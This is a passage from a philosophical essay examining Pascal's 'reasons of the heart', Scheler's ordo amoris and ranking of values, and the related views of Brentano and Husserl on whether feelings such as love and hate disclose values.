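The most famous line, in fragment 277 of Pascal's *Pensées*, is "The heart has its reasons, which reason does not know." Pascal is arguing with someone who has rejected religion. He says that the heart naturally loves God and naturally loves itself, and that it can harden itself against either. The unbeliever has kept the love of himself and dropped the love of God, so Pascal asks him, "Is it by reason that you love yourself?" Since the man did not reason his way into loving himself, he cannot dismiss the love of God merely because reasoning doesn't produce it. This is a fair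 reply to that one objection, but it does not imply that whatever the heart wants is right, though people often quote the line to excuse a love affair or a hunch that goes against their better judgment. Pascal thinks that this unbeliever's own heart has gone wrong.

In fragment 282 Pascal writes that we know first principles through the heart, and his examples are space, time, motion and number. Few people would associate this kind of knowledge with emotion. On his account, we know through the heart that space has three dimensions and that there are infinitely many numbers. We then use reason to prove, for example, that no square number is double another. The proof is deductive, but to follow it a person must already understand what numbers are. Pascal thinks it is as absurd to demand proofs of first principles as it would be to demand a direct intuition of every theorem.

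Pascal is answering sceptics, who point out that nobody can prove he isn't dreaming. He agrees, but thinks this shows only that reason is weak, since we still know we are awake. In the original French he says that the heart "feels" (*sent*) the three dimensions of space. To feel this is to see that it is so without inferring it from anything else, not to have an emotion. When Pascal describes faith in fragment 278 as "God felt by the heart", he uses the related word *sensible*, which also means "perceptible". The heart also loves, as the argument with the unbeliever makes clear, so "heart" covers more than insight. But a reader who takes it to mean emotion will misunderstand most of what Pascal says about it.

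Pascal is right that proofs have to start somewhere, but he is less convincing when he says that the starting points are as certain as anything we prove. Mathematicians have since described spaces with any number of dimensions, and whether physical space has exactly three is now a question for physics. Pascal himself worried about how to tell feeling from fancy. In fragment 274 he writes that the two are so alike that one person calls his own fancy a feeling, while another calls that person's feeling a fancy. We need a rule to tell them apart, but he says reason cannot supply one because it bends in every direction, "and thus there is no rule". He also admits that a Christian who believes without proofs may be unable to convince an unbeliever who claims the same kind of certainty.

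Pascal's friend the Duke of Roannez said that things pleased or shocked him at once, and that he discovered the reason only later. The duke took this reason to be the cause of his reaction, but Pascal suspected that he had found the reason because he had already reacted.

The phrase that mattered most to Scheler comes from fragment 283, where Pascal answers the complaint that the Bible is badly organised. "The heart has its own order", he writes, and the intellect has another, which proceeds by principle and demonstration. It would be ridiculous, he says, to try to prove that one deserves love by listing the causes of love in sequence. Christ, St Paul and Augustine, in his view, wanted to warm people rather than instruct them, so they kept digressing in ways that pointed back to their goal. The order of the heart in this fragment is a way of arranging what one says, not a ranking of things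 by their worth.

Pascal does rank things in fragment 793, which describes three orders of greatness. Kings and generals are great in the order of bodies, and thinkers such as Archimedes in the order of minds. Above both is charity, the love that comes from God. The smallest mind is worth more than all the stars and kingdoms together, because it knows them and itself, while they know nothing. All bodies and minds together are worth less than the smallest act of charity. People who care only about one kind of greatness cannot see the kinds above it, so a rich man may find nothing to admire in Archimedes. Zhang Wei's *"Ordo Amoris" and "Logique du Cœur"* connects the order of the heart with this order of charity. The connection has some basis, since Pascal names charity when he explains how Christ and Paul taught. But the heart also grasps number and space, even in unbelievers, so it cannot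 be the same as charity.

### What Scheler made of them

Scheler named Augustine and Pascal among the few philosophers who had challenged the ancient division of the mind into reason and sensibility, though he thought neither had worked out an alternative. In a passage of his *Formalism* that Zhang quotes, he takes the heart's "reasons" to be eternal laws of feeling, loving and hating, as absolute as the laws of logic but not reducible to them. He also used Augustine's Latin phrase as the title of his essay "Ordo Amoris".

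Scheler seems to have known Augustine largely at second hand. In a chapter of Bermes and Henckmann's *Person und Wert* (2000), Johannes Schaber found that Scheler hardly ever quotes Augustine or cites a particular text. Scheler discussed Augustine at length only twice, in the essay "Love and Knowledge" (1915) and in notes for a talk in 1924. Schaber thinks it very likely that Scheler met Augustine's ideas through his teachers Rudolf Eucken and Wilhelm Dilthey, and through Wilhelm Windelband's history of philosophy. Eucken's popular book on the great thinkers included Augustine's definition of virtue as the order of love. Martin Heidegger told his students in 1921 that Scheler's philosophy was second-hand Augustinianism "dressed up with phenomenology".

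As early as 1906, Scheler wrote to Georg von Hertling, a Catholic philosopher in Munich, that Kant had wrongly lumped pure love together with sensory feelings, and he named Augustinianism, Pascal and Eucken as his teachers on this subject. Scheler may have been flattering Hertling, who had published a biography of Augustine, since Scheler was trying to move to Munich at the time. Schaber considers this unlikely, because Scheler's interest in Augustine was always in his concept of love, which Scheler had not learned about from Hertling.

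In "Love and Knowledge" Scheler credits Augustine with discovering that love comes before knowledge. He argues that Greek philosophers had made love depend on what a person already knows, whereas Augustine saw that people perceive and think about only what interests them, and that their interest depends on what they love. Román Ortiz (2014), in *La influencia de San Agustín en el concepto de amor en Scheler*, finds support for this reading in Augustine's remark that nobody knows a good perfectly without loving it perfectly. The remark ties knowledge to love, but it doesn't show that love comes first, because a person could need love to know a thing fully and still need some acquaintance with it before loving it. Augustine's description of the just person as someone who judges things without prejudice also fits Scheler's account rather badly.

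Román Ortiz also disputes two of Scheler's criticisms of Augustine. Scheler complained that Augustine never freed himself from Greek intellectualism. Román Ortiz thinks this is partly true of the early writings, where virtue is an order of reason, but not of the later ones. Scheler also accused Augustine of treating evil as a mere lack of good, but for Augustine moral evil includes something a person actively does, since the miser's will prefers gold to justice. Román Ortiz concludes that Scheler was an Augustinian of a sort who adapted what he borrowed to his own system, and he objects that this system gives the will too small a role.

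Augustine and Scheler also disagree about where the order comes from. In Augustine, a thing's place depends on its relation to God. Scheler, who was still a Catholic when he wrote these works, agreed that God is the source of all values, but held that people are aware of the value of the holy before they have an idea of God, and that this value guides their ideas of him. This lets Scheler describe a ranking of values that a person could recognise without accepting any theology, which Augustine did not attempt.

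Scheler is further from Pascal than from Augustine. Zhang observes that the order of love is not a major theme in the *Pensées*, and that Pascal named the logic of the heart without working it out, so he gave Scheler inspiration more than a theory. Scheler turned Pascal's remark about how to teach into a claim about the laws of feeling. He also made the heart an organ for values, whereas Pascal thought we know geometry through the heart too. That weakens Pascal as an ally against Kant, who also held that our knowledge of space rests on intuition and not on proof alone. A Kantian could accept everything in fragment 282 about space and number, and still deny that we know in the same way that cruelty is bad. Scheler can fairly take an analogy from Pascal. If people know some truths for certain without proving them, the lack of a proof that cruelty is bad does not show that they don't know it.

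### Vance and Pope Francis

In a television interview in late January 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance, a Catholic, appealed to *ordo amoris*, the order of love, to argue that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their country, and only then consider the rest of the world. Pope Francis publicly disagreed. On 10 February he wrote to the American bishops that people discover the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger, and on a love that "builds a fraternity open to all, without exception". In *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine says that we should love all people equally but, since we cannot help everyone, should pay special regard to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to us, as if by lot. This supports Vance on whom to help first, but not on whom to love most.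 It also supports Francis, because the injured man was a stranger whom circumstance had put in the Samaritan's path. Thomas Aquinas, who developed the idea in the thirteenth century, held that a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if his father's need is less urgent. He thought that no general rule can settle whom to help when one person is closer and another needs more, and that it takes a prudent person to judge.

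## Feeling as a way of being aware of values

Vance and Pope Francis both looked to Christian teaching to learn which loves are right. Franz Brentano, a philosopher in Vienna who had given up the priesthood, thought people could learn this without relying on authority. He explained how in a lecture to the Vienna Law Society in January 1889, published in English as *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1902). Husserl and Scheler adopted his idea that feelings can be correct or incorrect, but they disagreed with him and with each other about how feeling makes knowledge of values possible.

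### Brentano on correct love

According to Brentano, every mental act is directed at something. Nobody hears without hearing something, or hopes without hoping for something. He sorts mental acts into three classes by how they are directed. In a *presentation*, a person simply has something in mind, such as a colour or a golden mountain. In a *judgment*, she also accepts or rejects it. Saying "God" expresses an idea, for example, while saying "There is a God" expresses a belief. The third class consists of emotions and acts of will, in which she loves or hates what she has in mind. Brentano uses "love" and "hate" broadly, for anything from a mild liking to a firm decision.

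Judgments and emotions, unlike presentations, come in opposed pairs. A person can accept or reject a thing, and can love or hate it, but there is only one way to have black in mind. Brentano concludes that of two opposed judgments about a thing, one is correct, and that the same holds of love and hate. He then defines the true as what it is correct to accept, and the good as what it is correct to love. But opposition alone doesn't show that one side is correct. One person likes coriander and another can't stand it, and neither seems to be mistaken, as Brentano himself later allows about tastes in general.

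Brentano still has to explain how anyone can tell that a love is correct, since loving a thing does not prove it good. Like Augustine, he mentions the miser, who at first wanted money for what it would buy and came by habit to want it for its own sake. To find out how a correct love differs from the miser's, Brentano turns to judgment. People cannot help trusting their senses and recent memories, and they are often right to, but he calls these judgments "blind" because nothing in them marks them as correct. Other judgments are self-evident, such as the judgment that a thing cannot both be and not be, or a person's judgment that she is now hearing a sound. It would be ridiculous to ask someone for her reason for believing the first of these. Strong conviction does not make a judgment self-evident, because people hold some prejudices without the slightest doubt and cannot shake them off even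 after seeing that they are false.

Brentano finds the same difference among emotions. The pleasure people take in certain flavours is blind, but the pleasure they take in understanding something is of a higher kind, which he describes as having "the character of rightness". If another species enjoyed flavours that disgust us, he argues, we would call that a matter of taste, but if it loved error for its own sake and hated insight, we would say that it loved something bad. Our preference for insight may feel no more compelling than our preference for sweet things, so Brentano thinks its strength cannot explain why we judge the two cases differently. He adds that it is correct to prefer joy to sadness, unless it is joy in something bad, and that correct love is itself good. He accepts that some good things may never arouse a love that we can recognise as correct, in which case we cannot know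 that they are good.

The example of the imaginary species supports the claim that people do not treat all preferences alike, but it does not show that they learn insight is good by loving it. They might already believe it is good and approve of the love for that reason. Brentano's comparison with self-evident judgment also gives his view too little support. Someone who rejects the principle of contradiction has trouble saying anything definite, including that she rejects it, but a creature that loved error could describe its preference consistently.

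The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore raised a related difficulty in his 1903 review of Brentano's *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. He objected that people cannot get the concept of good merely from loving something, even if their love is correct, because they must also perceive that it is correct. Brentano can agree, but then his whole account depends on this perceived correctness. Baldwin points out in *La valeur intrinsèque chez Brentano et Moore* (1999) that Brentano does not say what it is for a love to be correct. Brentano refers readers to their own experience of correct love and compares it with the experience of an evident judgment. Baldwin nevertheless thinks that this position has many advantages over Moore's more abstract realism about value.

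Brentano held that a person discovers that insight is good by noticing something about her own love of insight. Scheler thought that the feeling itself could make her aware of the value. This requires a feeling to be about something in its own right, not just to accompany a thought. Husserl had already argued that many feelings are about something in this way.

### Husserl on joy and burns

Husserl, who had studied with Brentano, discusses feelings in the fifth of his *Logical Investigations*, which is abridged in English in *The Shorter Logical Investigations* (2001). His opponents held that a feeling is only a state. On their view, someone who is glad about a letter has a thought about the letter and a pleasant feeling that accompanies the thought but isn't about anything.

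Husserl replies that association alone would not make her joy a joy about the letter. The idea of Naples may remind someone of Vesuvius, but that does not turn it into an idea of Vesuvius. Pleasure is pleasure in something, and he finds pleasure without anything pleasant as unthinkable as a conviction without anything one is convinced of. Nor can we replace this directedness with a causal link. A painting of a battle between centaurs may please someone just as a beautiful landscape does, although there are no centaurs to cause her pleasure. She takes pleasure in the battle as it appears to her.

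Husserl argues that the word "feeling" covers two things that do not belong to one class. *Feeling-acts*, such as joy, liking and disapproval, are directed at objects, while *feeling-sensations*, such as the pain of a burn or the relish of food, are not. He classes the pain of a burn with sensations such as roughness and redness. People connect the pain with a finger and a hot pan, but they connect sensations of touch with the body and outside objects in the same way, and nobody supposes that a bare sensation of touch is directed at anything. The pain supplies material that a person interprets when she perceives her finger as burnt.

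Many emotions combine the two. Someone who rejoices at a happy event has the event in mind and also feels a pleasant sensation. She locates the sensation in herself, but it seems to belong to the event as well, so that the event looks "as if bathed in a rosy gleam". She is glad about the event as it appears with this colouring. The pleasant excitement may continue for a while after she stops thinking about the event, and then she simply feels good.

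Husserl's description captures well how joy can fade into a good mood. But Hume could have accepted the rosy gleam, which is close to his own image of sentiment gilding objects with borrowed colours. Husserl's argument establishes that joy is about the event, but leaves open whether joy makes us aware of a value the event has or only makes the event look better.

Husserl also followed Brentano in holding that feeling-acts depend on presentations. A person can think of an event without being glad about it, but she cannot be glad about it without having it in mind. Husserl says that the presentation *founds* the joy, meaning that the joy gets its object from the presentation and is then itself directed at that object. He does not mean that the presentation causes the joy as a separate effect, as a blow causes a bruise. Scheler agreed that only some feelings are directed at objects, but he rejected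 this account of how those feelings get their objects.

### Having a pain and feeling it

In his *Formalism*, Scheler distinguishes a feeling-state (*Gefühl*) from the act of feeling it (*Fühlen*), using pain as his evidence. A runner whose legs burn in the last mile of a race may suffer the burning, endure it, put up with it or even enjoy it. Scheler argues that the pain can be the same in every case, so her way of feeling it must vary. Attention alone doesn't explain the difference, because a patient who observes a pain closely to describe it to a doctor is doing almost the opposite of suffering it. Scheler also thinks that people who are equally sensitive to pain can suffer from it to very different degrees.

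The example shows that a complete description of the pain's quality and strength would leave out how the runner takes it. It is less clear that the description would leave out a kind of feeling. If she endures the burning, she may simply have decided to keep going, and if she enjoys it, she may be pleased at the proof of how hard she is trying. Scheler partly conceded this in a passage quoted by Zhang (2010) in *Das intentionale Fühlen und der wertende Akt in der phänomenologischen Ethik*, where he says that words like "suffer" and "endure" stand for varying kinds of feeling and of a willing that builds on it. The pain itself might also change with her attitude, in which case she would not be feeling one pain in several ways.

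Even if Scheler is right about pain, the runner has only become aware of the condition of her own legs. He distinguishes feeling such a condition from feeling the character of a scene, such as the calm of a river or the sadness of a landscape, which a person can do without being calm or sad. He distinguishes both from feeling a value, such as the beauty of the river or the nobility of an action, and holds that only feeling a value gives knowledge. The case of pain can therefore at most make his main claim easier to accept, because if feeling something differs from being in a state, people may be able to feel things other than their own states.

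Scheler treats only sensory feelings, such as a toothache or the pleasure of a caress, as mere states. He thinks that bodily well-being and sadness are states too, but that they also refer to the value of something. Velázquez gives the examples of someone who feels well as she breathes in the freshness of the grass and someone who is sad at losing a person she loved.

In Scheler's theory, feeling a value is the simplest of the acts that make people aware of values. He places *preferring* above it, in which a person becomes aware that one value is higher than another. She can prefer without choosing, as when she finds courage nobler than cleverness but has no decision to make. Scheler puts love and hate at the top, because love widens the range of values a person can feel and hate narrows it.

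Many things people call emotions are missing from this list. Scheler thinks we discover nothing through anger, because a person has to feel that something is bad before she can respond with anger. In Velázquez's example, someone who comes across a viper may feel its danger and respond with fear, or feel its power and respond with awe. Scheler would therefore correct the description of Ruth as becoming aware of the cruelty by being indignant. On his view, she felt the cruelty first, however briefly, and then responded with indignation. Later theorists of emotion disagree about whether this earlier step exists.

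The best evidence that feeling is a way of being aware of values is that people can be aware of a value without having the matching emotional response. Scheler observes that people are distressed when they cannot be as sad as the death of someone they loved demands. A woman who is numb at her brother's funeral has no doubt that she has lost something precious, and she is troubled that her grief does not match the loss. So her grief cannot be what makes her aware of how much she has lost. A Kantian, however, could say that she *judges* the loss to be terrible, and the example does not show that she must feel it to be so.

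### Whether thinking could do the same work

To answer the Kantian, Scheler has to show that people could not work out values from neutral facts. He claims that a word like "charming" or "noble" does not stand for any property that we could describe without using value words. We can't find such a property in all charming things, because a charming tune, child and village do not share a shape, a size or a material. We might find one if we considered only vases, such as a slender neck, but that would explain only what makes vases charming.

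Scheler says the same of moral words. Blows, jokes and silences can all be cruel, but many are not. Yet he thinks a person can sometimes grasp a moral value from a single action, which would be odd if she had to compare many cases and pick out a common feature. He also sees a moral danger in looking for neutral marks of goodness. People who identify the good with the members of a certain class or party confuse a value with the people they think have it, which Scheler calls a kind of pharisaism.

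The argument gives good reason to think that value words are not abbreviations for neutral descriptions, but values could still depend on neutral facts. If two acts of mockery were exactly alike in what the speaker said, to whom, with what intention and with what effect, it is hard to see how only one could be cruel.

The argument does not justify the further conclusion that people know values by feeling. Moore maintained in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" is indefinable, but did not conclude that we learn what is good by feeling. Hume can explain the failed search for a common property by saying that what charming things have in common is the response they produce in us. Many ordinary words are also hard to define but do not name a special quality. Ludwig Wittgenstein later made this point about "game", which covers chess, football and a child throwing a ball at a wall.

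Scheler also argues that people often notice a thing's value before they can say what the value depends on, and he compares the value to a messenger that arrives ahead of the thing. A visitor may find a room friendly as soon as she walks in, and only later notice the low light and the worn chairs. A man may repel us although we cannot say what is wrong with him, and a reader may be sure that a poem is beautiful long before she can point to the lines that make it so.

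Familiar experiences like these count against the view that people always infer values from features they have already identified. They are weaker evidence that awareness of the value comes before any perception of the features. The visitor saw the light and the chairs as she came in, and may have reacted to them without realising it. The same could be true of Pascal's friend the Duke of Roannez, who found his reasons only after he had reacted. Nor does the speed of a reaction show that it is correct, since someone may feel at once that a stranger is untrustworthy because of his accent.

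Scheler claims that a mind that could only perceive and think would be completely blind to values. Observing its own mental states would not help, he adds, because it would find only more facts about itself. Here Scheler disagrees with Brentano, who thought that people discover what is good by noticing that their love is correct. Scheler thinks people become aware of values while feeling, preferring, loving and hating things in the world, without having to look inward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "value-ception" and compares it to sight, since on Scheler's view we "see" the beauty of a painting just as we see its colours.

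Suppose that a mind of this kind watched Ruth's meeting. It would hear the mocking voice and see the colleague go red. If it had studied enough other cases, it might predict perfectly what people will call cruel. A Kantian would add that it could also work out that the manager was using his colleague merely as a means. Scheler can reply that, like the colour-blind driver who reports the traffic light correctly, it would know which actions are cruel but not what their cruelty is. This reply works only if cruelty, like red, is a quality that a person has to encounter for herself. Neither the undefinability of value words nor the speed of first impressions establishes that, so the claim about value-blindness is more a statement of Scheler's position than an argument for it.

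It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people need feeling to acquire the concept of cruelty, though they can often apply it by thinking. People who have once felt the cruelty of something can recognise cruelty later without feeling much, as a judge may after a long week of trials. But someone who had never felt anything for anyone probably could not understand why people call certain blows, jokes and silences cruel. Kant could accept this as an account of how people learn the concept and still insist that only reason can show why cruelty is wrong.

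### Whether a feeling needs something in mind first

Scheler broke with Husserl over whether a person must have a thing in mind before she can feel a value. Zhang explains the disagreement with the example of someone enjoying a musical note. In Husserl's analysis, she has a sensation of sound, hears the note, and takes pleasure in the note her hearing presents. In Scheler's analysis, the hearing and the feeling are independent acts. Her hearing is directed at the note and her feeling at a value, so the feeling does not need another act to supply its object. She may also be in a pleasant state, but connecting that state with the note takes a further act.

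Scheler reversed Husserl's order. He held it to be an essential law that awareness of value precedes every act of presenting something. Guido Cusinato starts with this point when he summarises Scheler's view of emotions in his introduction to *Max Scheler and the Emotional Turn* (2015). Cusinato explains that, for Scheler, feelings are the origin of every cognitive process rather than its end product, because people's primary relation to the world is emotional.

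Husserl admitted in a manuscript of 1909–10 that his own position gave him a great deal of trouble. He called an act *objectifying* if it gives a person an object, and he counted perceptions and presentations as objectifying, but not feelings. In lectures on ethics from around the same time, he saw that this distinction was hard to maintain. If values appear to people in feeling, then values are objects and feelings are objectifying too, so the distinction fails. But if no value appears in feeling, it is unclear what feeling contributes to knowledge of values.

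Husserl tentatively proposed that feelings are directed at values, but that values become objects for a person only through a further act that builds on the feeling. He called valuing reason mute and in a certain way blind, and said that someone has to hold up the torch of logical reason to bring its norms to light. By 1913, in his *Ideas*, he was willing to call all acts, including those of feeling and will, "objectifying", though he kept the word in quotation marks. Zhang remarks that Scheler removed the quotation marks.

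Scheler's example of the friendly room is consistent with Husserl's view. Husserl had pointed out that a person can have something in mind indefinitely, as when the doorbell rings and she thinks only that something is there. The visitor who finds the room friendly has at least the room in mind, even if she could not describe it. Scheler would answer that people can be aware of a value apart from any thing that bears it, just as they can look at the red in a spectrum without taking it for the surface of an object. But even then they have a patch of red to look at, and Ruth could not have felt the cruelty of the reading without hearing it or hearing about it.

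Husserl therefore seems right that feeling the value of a thing depends on some awareness of the thing. One can accept this without accepting his early view that feeling adds no object of its own. A person must hear a melody to feel its beauty, but the beauty is not one of the notes. Someone who thinks that feeling discloses values can still agree with Scheler that hearing alone would not disclose them.

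Zhang suggests that Husserl and Scheler complement each other because they mean different kinds of dependence. Husserl's early claim is about what a feeling needs in order to have an object, while Scheler's is about how people come to perceive one thing rather than another. Husserl's later work on interest and motivation moved in the same direction as Scheler's. For example, parents may sleep through passing lorries but wake at their baby's faint cry. What they care about affects what they hear, although their alarm is still about the cry. Cases like this show that caring can guide perception, but not that an awareness of value precedes every perception, as Scheler's law states.

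## Love, hate and the ranking of values

Scheler thought that what a person loves determines what she notices, and therefore which values she can feel. Parents, for example, wake at their baby's cry without having decided to listen for it. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether people love the right things in the right order, and he tried to say what that order is.

### Love as a movement

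Someone who prefers courage to cleverness already has both values in view, whereas love, as Scheler describes it, involves no comparison. It is a movement from the value a person already feels in something towards a higher value it may have. Suppose a teacher has a sullen pupil who hands in careless essays. If she loves him in Scheler's sense, she stays open to finding more in him than she has seen, and she may come to feel the honesty in his refusal to flatter anyone. Colleagues who read the same essays notice only the carelessness. She can't have loved him for his honesty, since she didn't know about it when she began, and she isn't trying to reform him.

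Her love may still change him. In *Ordo Amoris* (Portuguese translation, 2012), an unfinished essay, Scheler writes that no reproach spurs people on as much as knowing that they fall short of the image a loving person has of them. He adds that the loving person took this image from them.

Scheler also makes the much larger claim that a human being is a loving being before a thinking or a willing one. He thinks the values a person can feel set the limits of what she can know, and that things outside those limits mean nothing to her.

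Scheler thinks that a lover sees what others miss, contrary to the common saying that love is blind. The teacher's case shows how this could happen, but she could also be sentimental and have invented the honesty. It doesn't help much to say that a lover takes her image of someone from the person himself, since an infatuated lover would say the same.

### Whether hate discloses anything

For Scheler, hate moves in the opposite direction from love, towards the lower values of its object. A person who hates someone gradually loses the ability to feel what is good in him, until she feels only the bad. Wendt explains in *Is there axiological symmetry between love and hate?* that Scheler treats love and hate as symmetrical with respect to values, and contrasts both with indifference. Scheler distinguishes three levels of hate, which he calls bad, evil and devilish, to match three levels of love.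 Neither love nor hate exists at the level of mere pleasure or usefulness, so nobody can love or hate a food in this sense.

Scheler holds that hate depends on love. He quotes the French bishop Bossuet, who said that he detested illness only because he loved health. On Scheler's view, a person must love some positive value before she can hate anything for lacking or opposing it. She need not have once loved the thing she hates, and Scheler grants that someone can hate a stranger on sight. He concludes that wherever there is hatred, someone's love is disordered, though not necessarily the hater's, because hatred can spread far from its source.

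Suppose the colleague whose report was read out in a mocking voice comes to hate the manager who read it. He watches the manager closely and notices, as no one else has, that the manager regularly presents junior people's ideas as his own. Cases like this support Wendt's view that hate can reveal negative values, and that we misunderstand it if we treat it as the reverse of love. Wendt quotes Íngrid Vendrell Ferran, who wrote in 2018 that hatred has "heuristic value" because it can help people discover ugly sides of human beings that they tend to overlook.

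Aurel Kolnai, who published a long essay on hatred in 1935, thought that disgust discloses something but found no quality of "the odious" for hatred to disclose, as Vendrell Ferran (2020) explains in *Aurel Kolnai*. Disgust at a liar, for example, may point to a kind of moral rot. Whom a person hates, he thought, depends partly on her own history. He also denied that love and hatred are symmetrical. In his view, people can love many more things than they can hate, and a liking grows into love more easily than a dislike grows into hatred. Love also takes many forms, while hatred always aims to destroy its object, if only symbolically. *Love and Hatred* locates the asymmetry elsewhere, arguing that the two motivate people in similar ways and differ mainly in their normative status, which depends on whether a person's pursuits track what is valuable.

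*In hate we trust* gives another reason for caution. It argues that hatred has a vague focus and tends to spread from individuals to groups. On this account, hatred gets its power from the hater's commitment to hating, not from anything in particular its targets have done. The colleague's hatred made him pay attention, but he discovered the manager's habit by listening in meetings and feeling that it was unfair. Someone who didn't hate the manager could have done the same. And if the manager defends a junior employee, the colleague will probably suspect a trick. So hate can lead a person to look for real faults, but it doesn't help her judge whether she has found them.

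Another question is whether anyone ought to hate. In *Can it Be or Feel Right to Hate?*, Szanto (2021) distinguishes a moral sense in which hatred can be inappropriate from a non-moral one. Wendt concludes that the concepts of hate crime and hate speech lose their apparent justification once we stop treating hate as simply the inverse of love. That doesn't follow, because a legislator can object to attacks on people because of their race or religion without any theory of what hatred discloses.

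### Why love is not sympathy

In *The Nature of Sympathy* (1913, enlarged 1923), Scheler argues that philosophers who based ethics on sympathy had failed to distinguish several kinds of shared feeling. In his best-known example, two parents stand beside the body of their dead child. They feel one sorrow together, and neither has to find out that the other is grieving. A friend who joins them and is sorry for them has *fellow-feeling*. Her sorrow is about theirs but separate from it.

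The friend has to grasp what they are going through before she can feel for them. Scheler calls this *vicarious feeling*, and it doesn't require her to care. A novelist needs it to write a convincing murderer, and people sometimes say they can see exactly how someone feels but have no pity for him. A cruel person needs it too, because he could not enjoy his victim's pain without grasping it. Someone who fails to notice the pain is merely insensitive. The mocking manager had to sense his colleague's embarrassment to know which sentences to linger over. A person can therefore be aware of someone else's suffering without responding to it as bad.

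In *contagion*, by contrast, a feeling passes from one person to another without anyone needing to understand it. Someone who walks into a cheerful pub may cheer up without knowing what the others are happy about. Scheler used this distinction against Friedrich Nietzsche, who had complained that pity multiplies suffering. A person who catches someone else's gloom becomes gloomy too, and is likely to attend to their own mood instead of to the other person. The same distinction weakens Kant's reason for denying a duty to suffer along with a friend whom no one can help, since the friend may want company in his grief rather than a second sufferer.

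*Identification* goes further still, because a person loses the sense of being separate. Scheler's example is a small girl who, while playing mother with her doll, feels that she is her own mother. *Max Scheler and Adam Smith on Sympathy* notes that he thought contagion and identification were especially typical of mass movements, which were growing in Europe when he wrote. People in a crowd can share a feeling intensely without understanding one another.

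Scheler gives several reasons for distinguishing love even from fellow-feeling. Fellow-feeling is a reaction to what someone else feels, while love is spontaneous and can begin when the other person feels nothing in particular. Fellow-feeling also takes no account of value. A person can share a friend's delight at a rival's disgrace without making that delight any better. And we can pity people we don't love, which is why pity often humiliates them. Szegedi, in *Ordo amoris és amor inordinatus*, likewise stresses that love in Scheler is a basic relation to the world that can't be derived from fellow-feeling.

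These distinctions are among the most convincing parts of Scheler's work. They count against any simple appeal to sympathy, but they are a weaker objection to Hume, who already required spectators to correct their sympathy from a general point of view. They also do not show that love discovers values, since someone could accept all of them and still think that love is just a lasting concern for another person's good.

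### The ranking

In *Formalism*, Scheler arranges values in four ranks. He uses "spiritual" to mean belonging to the mind, as art, law and science do, not religious.

| Rank | Values | Things that might bear them |
|---|---|---|
| Holy | holy and unholy | a saint, a place of worship |
| Spiritual | beautiful and ugly, just and unjust, knowledge of truth | a sonata, a fair verdict, a proof |
| Vital | noble and common, flourishing and ailing | a strong horse, a healthy old age |
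| Sensory | agreeable and disagreeable | a warm bath, a bitter pill |

Utility has an uncertain place in Scheler's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it a separate rank between pleasure and vitality, while Wendt groups it with the sensory values at the bottom. In *Formalism*, Scheler mainly treats the useful as a means to the agreeable, which would make it a dependent value without its own rank. This seems more sensible, although useful things also serve other ends, such as a chisel for making sculptures or a bandage for healing wounds.

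Scheler thought that a person's act is good when she tries to bring about a higher value rather than a lower one. Moral goodness therefore belongs to her act and is not one of the ranked values she aims at.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses sacrifice to show that people are aware of a ranking of values, as when someone avoids eating too much ice cream for the sake of her health. But people also sacrifice their health for pleasure, as Scheler did by smoking 60 to 80 cigarettes a day. A sacrifice shows what someone prefers, but not whether she is right to prefer it.

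### A meal and a friendship

Scheler denied that anyone could deduce the ranking, because he thought people become aware of it by preferring one value to another. But he also described five marks that go with a higher value. We can apply them to the soup Nadia has for lunch and to her friendship with Tomas. The soup is a sensory good. Scheler would put the friendship among the spiritual goods, because Nadia values Tomas as a person and not just for the fun they have.

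*Higher values last.* The pleasure of the soup is gone by mid-afternoon, while the friendship may go on for decades. Scheler means that some values present themselves as lasting, however long the things that have them survive. A fire can destroy a great painting in a minute without making it a lesser painting. It would be odd for Nadia to tell Tomas that she will be his friend until Thursday, but not odd for her to want soup until she is full. This mark distinguishes friendship from soup, but it also distinguishes a blood feud from a passing irritation, and no one would call the feud higher on that account. Scheler could answer that a feud has a negative value and so is lower from the start, but then we need to know which values are positive before we can use the mark.

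*Higher values are less divisible.* If Nadia gives Tomas half her soup, each of them has half the enjoyment. But their friendship can't be divided, and neither has less of it because the other has it too. Scheler thought that people therefore compete for material goods, while spiritual goods can unite them. However, this test sometimes gives the wrong result, ranking a purely sensory pleasure above friendship. Everyone on a beach can enjoy the sun's warmth without using it up, but Nadia has only so many free evenings, and a new friend may leave her less time for Tomas.

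Scheler holds that lower values depend on higher ones. On his account, the useful would have no value if nothing were agreeable, and the agreeable would have none without life. He also claims that life would have no value without spiritual values, and that all values ultimately depend on the value of an infinite personal spirit, or God. The early steps are plausible, but soup and friendship aren't related in this way. A hermit with no friends can enjoy his soup, and its pleasantness doesn't seem to depend on the value of friendship in general.

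In the ordinary sense, the higher value depends on the lower, because Nadia can't be anyone's friend if she doesn't eat. Scheler would reply that food keeps her alive but does not make her friendship valuable. That distinction is fair, but the philosopher Nicolai Hartmann, who adopted much of Scheler's ethics in the 1920s, thought that the lower values had a strength of their own. He argued that higher values deserve more admiration, but that violating lower ones is usually worse. Killing someone, for example, is worse than failing to be a good friend to him.

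*Higher values satisfy more deeply.* Scheler distinguishes depth from intensity. When Nadia is starving, the soup may give her more intense pleasure than Tomas has ever given her. But even an excellent lunch leaves her restless if she has just quarrelled with him, and she hardly minds a bad one when all is well between them. In "Ordo Amoris", Scheler contrasts a pleasure-seeker, who gets less satisfaction from each new object and moves on faster and faster, with someone whose love of a person or a subject satisfies her more as she goes further into it.

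Depth of satisfaction is Scheler's most persuasive mark of a higher value, since many readers will recognise the experience. A quarrel can spoil a meal, but severe hunger can also spoil a friendship. And a miser may find his deepest satisfaction in coins. Scheler has to say either that the miser's satisfaction isn't really deep or that his heart is out of order, and both replies rely on the ranking that the mark was meant to support.

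*Higher values are less relative to those who feel them.* Scheler regarded this mark as the fundamental one. Soup is agreeable only to creatures with a sense of taste, and nothing would be agreeable to a being without a body, but such a being could still value friendship. It doesn't matter that only Nadia and Tomas enjoy this particular friendship, since Scheler is concerned with what kind of being can feel a value, not which individuals do.

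Yet a creature that lived alone by nature would have no use for friendship. Scheler would presumably say that this creature misses a value that is there, while the bodiless being that can't taste soup misses nothing. He needs a reason for treating the two cases differently, because otherwise the fundamental mark just restates the claim that friendship is higher.

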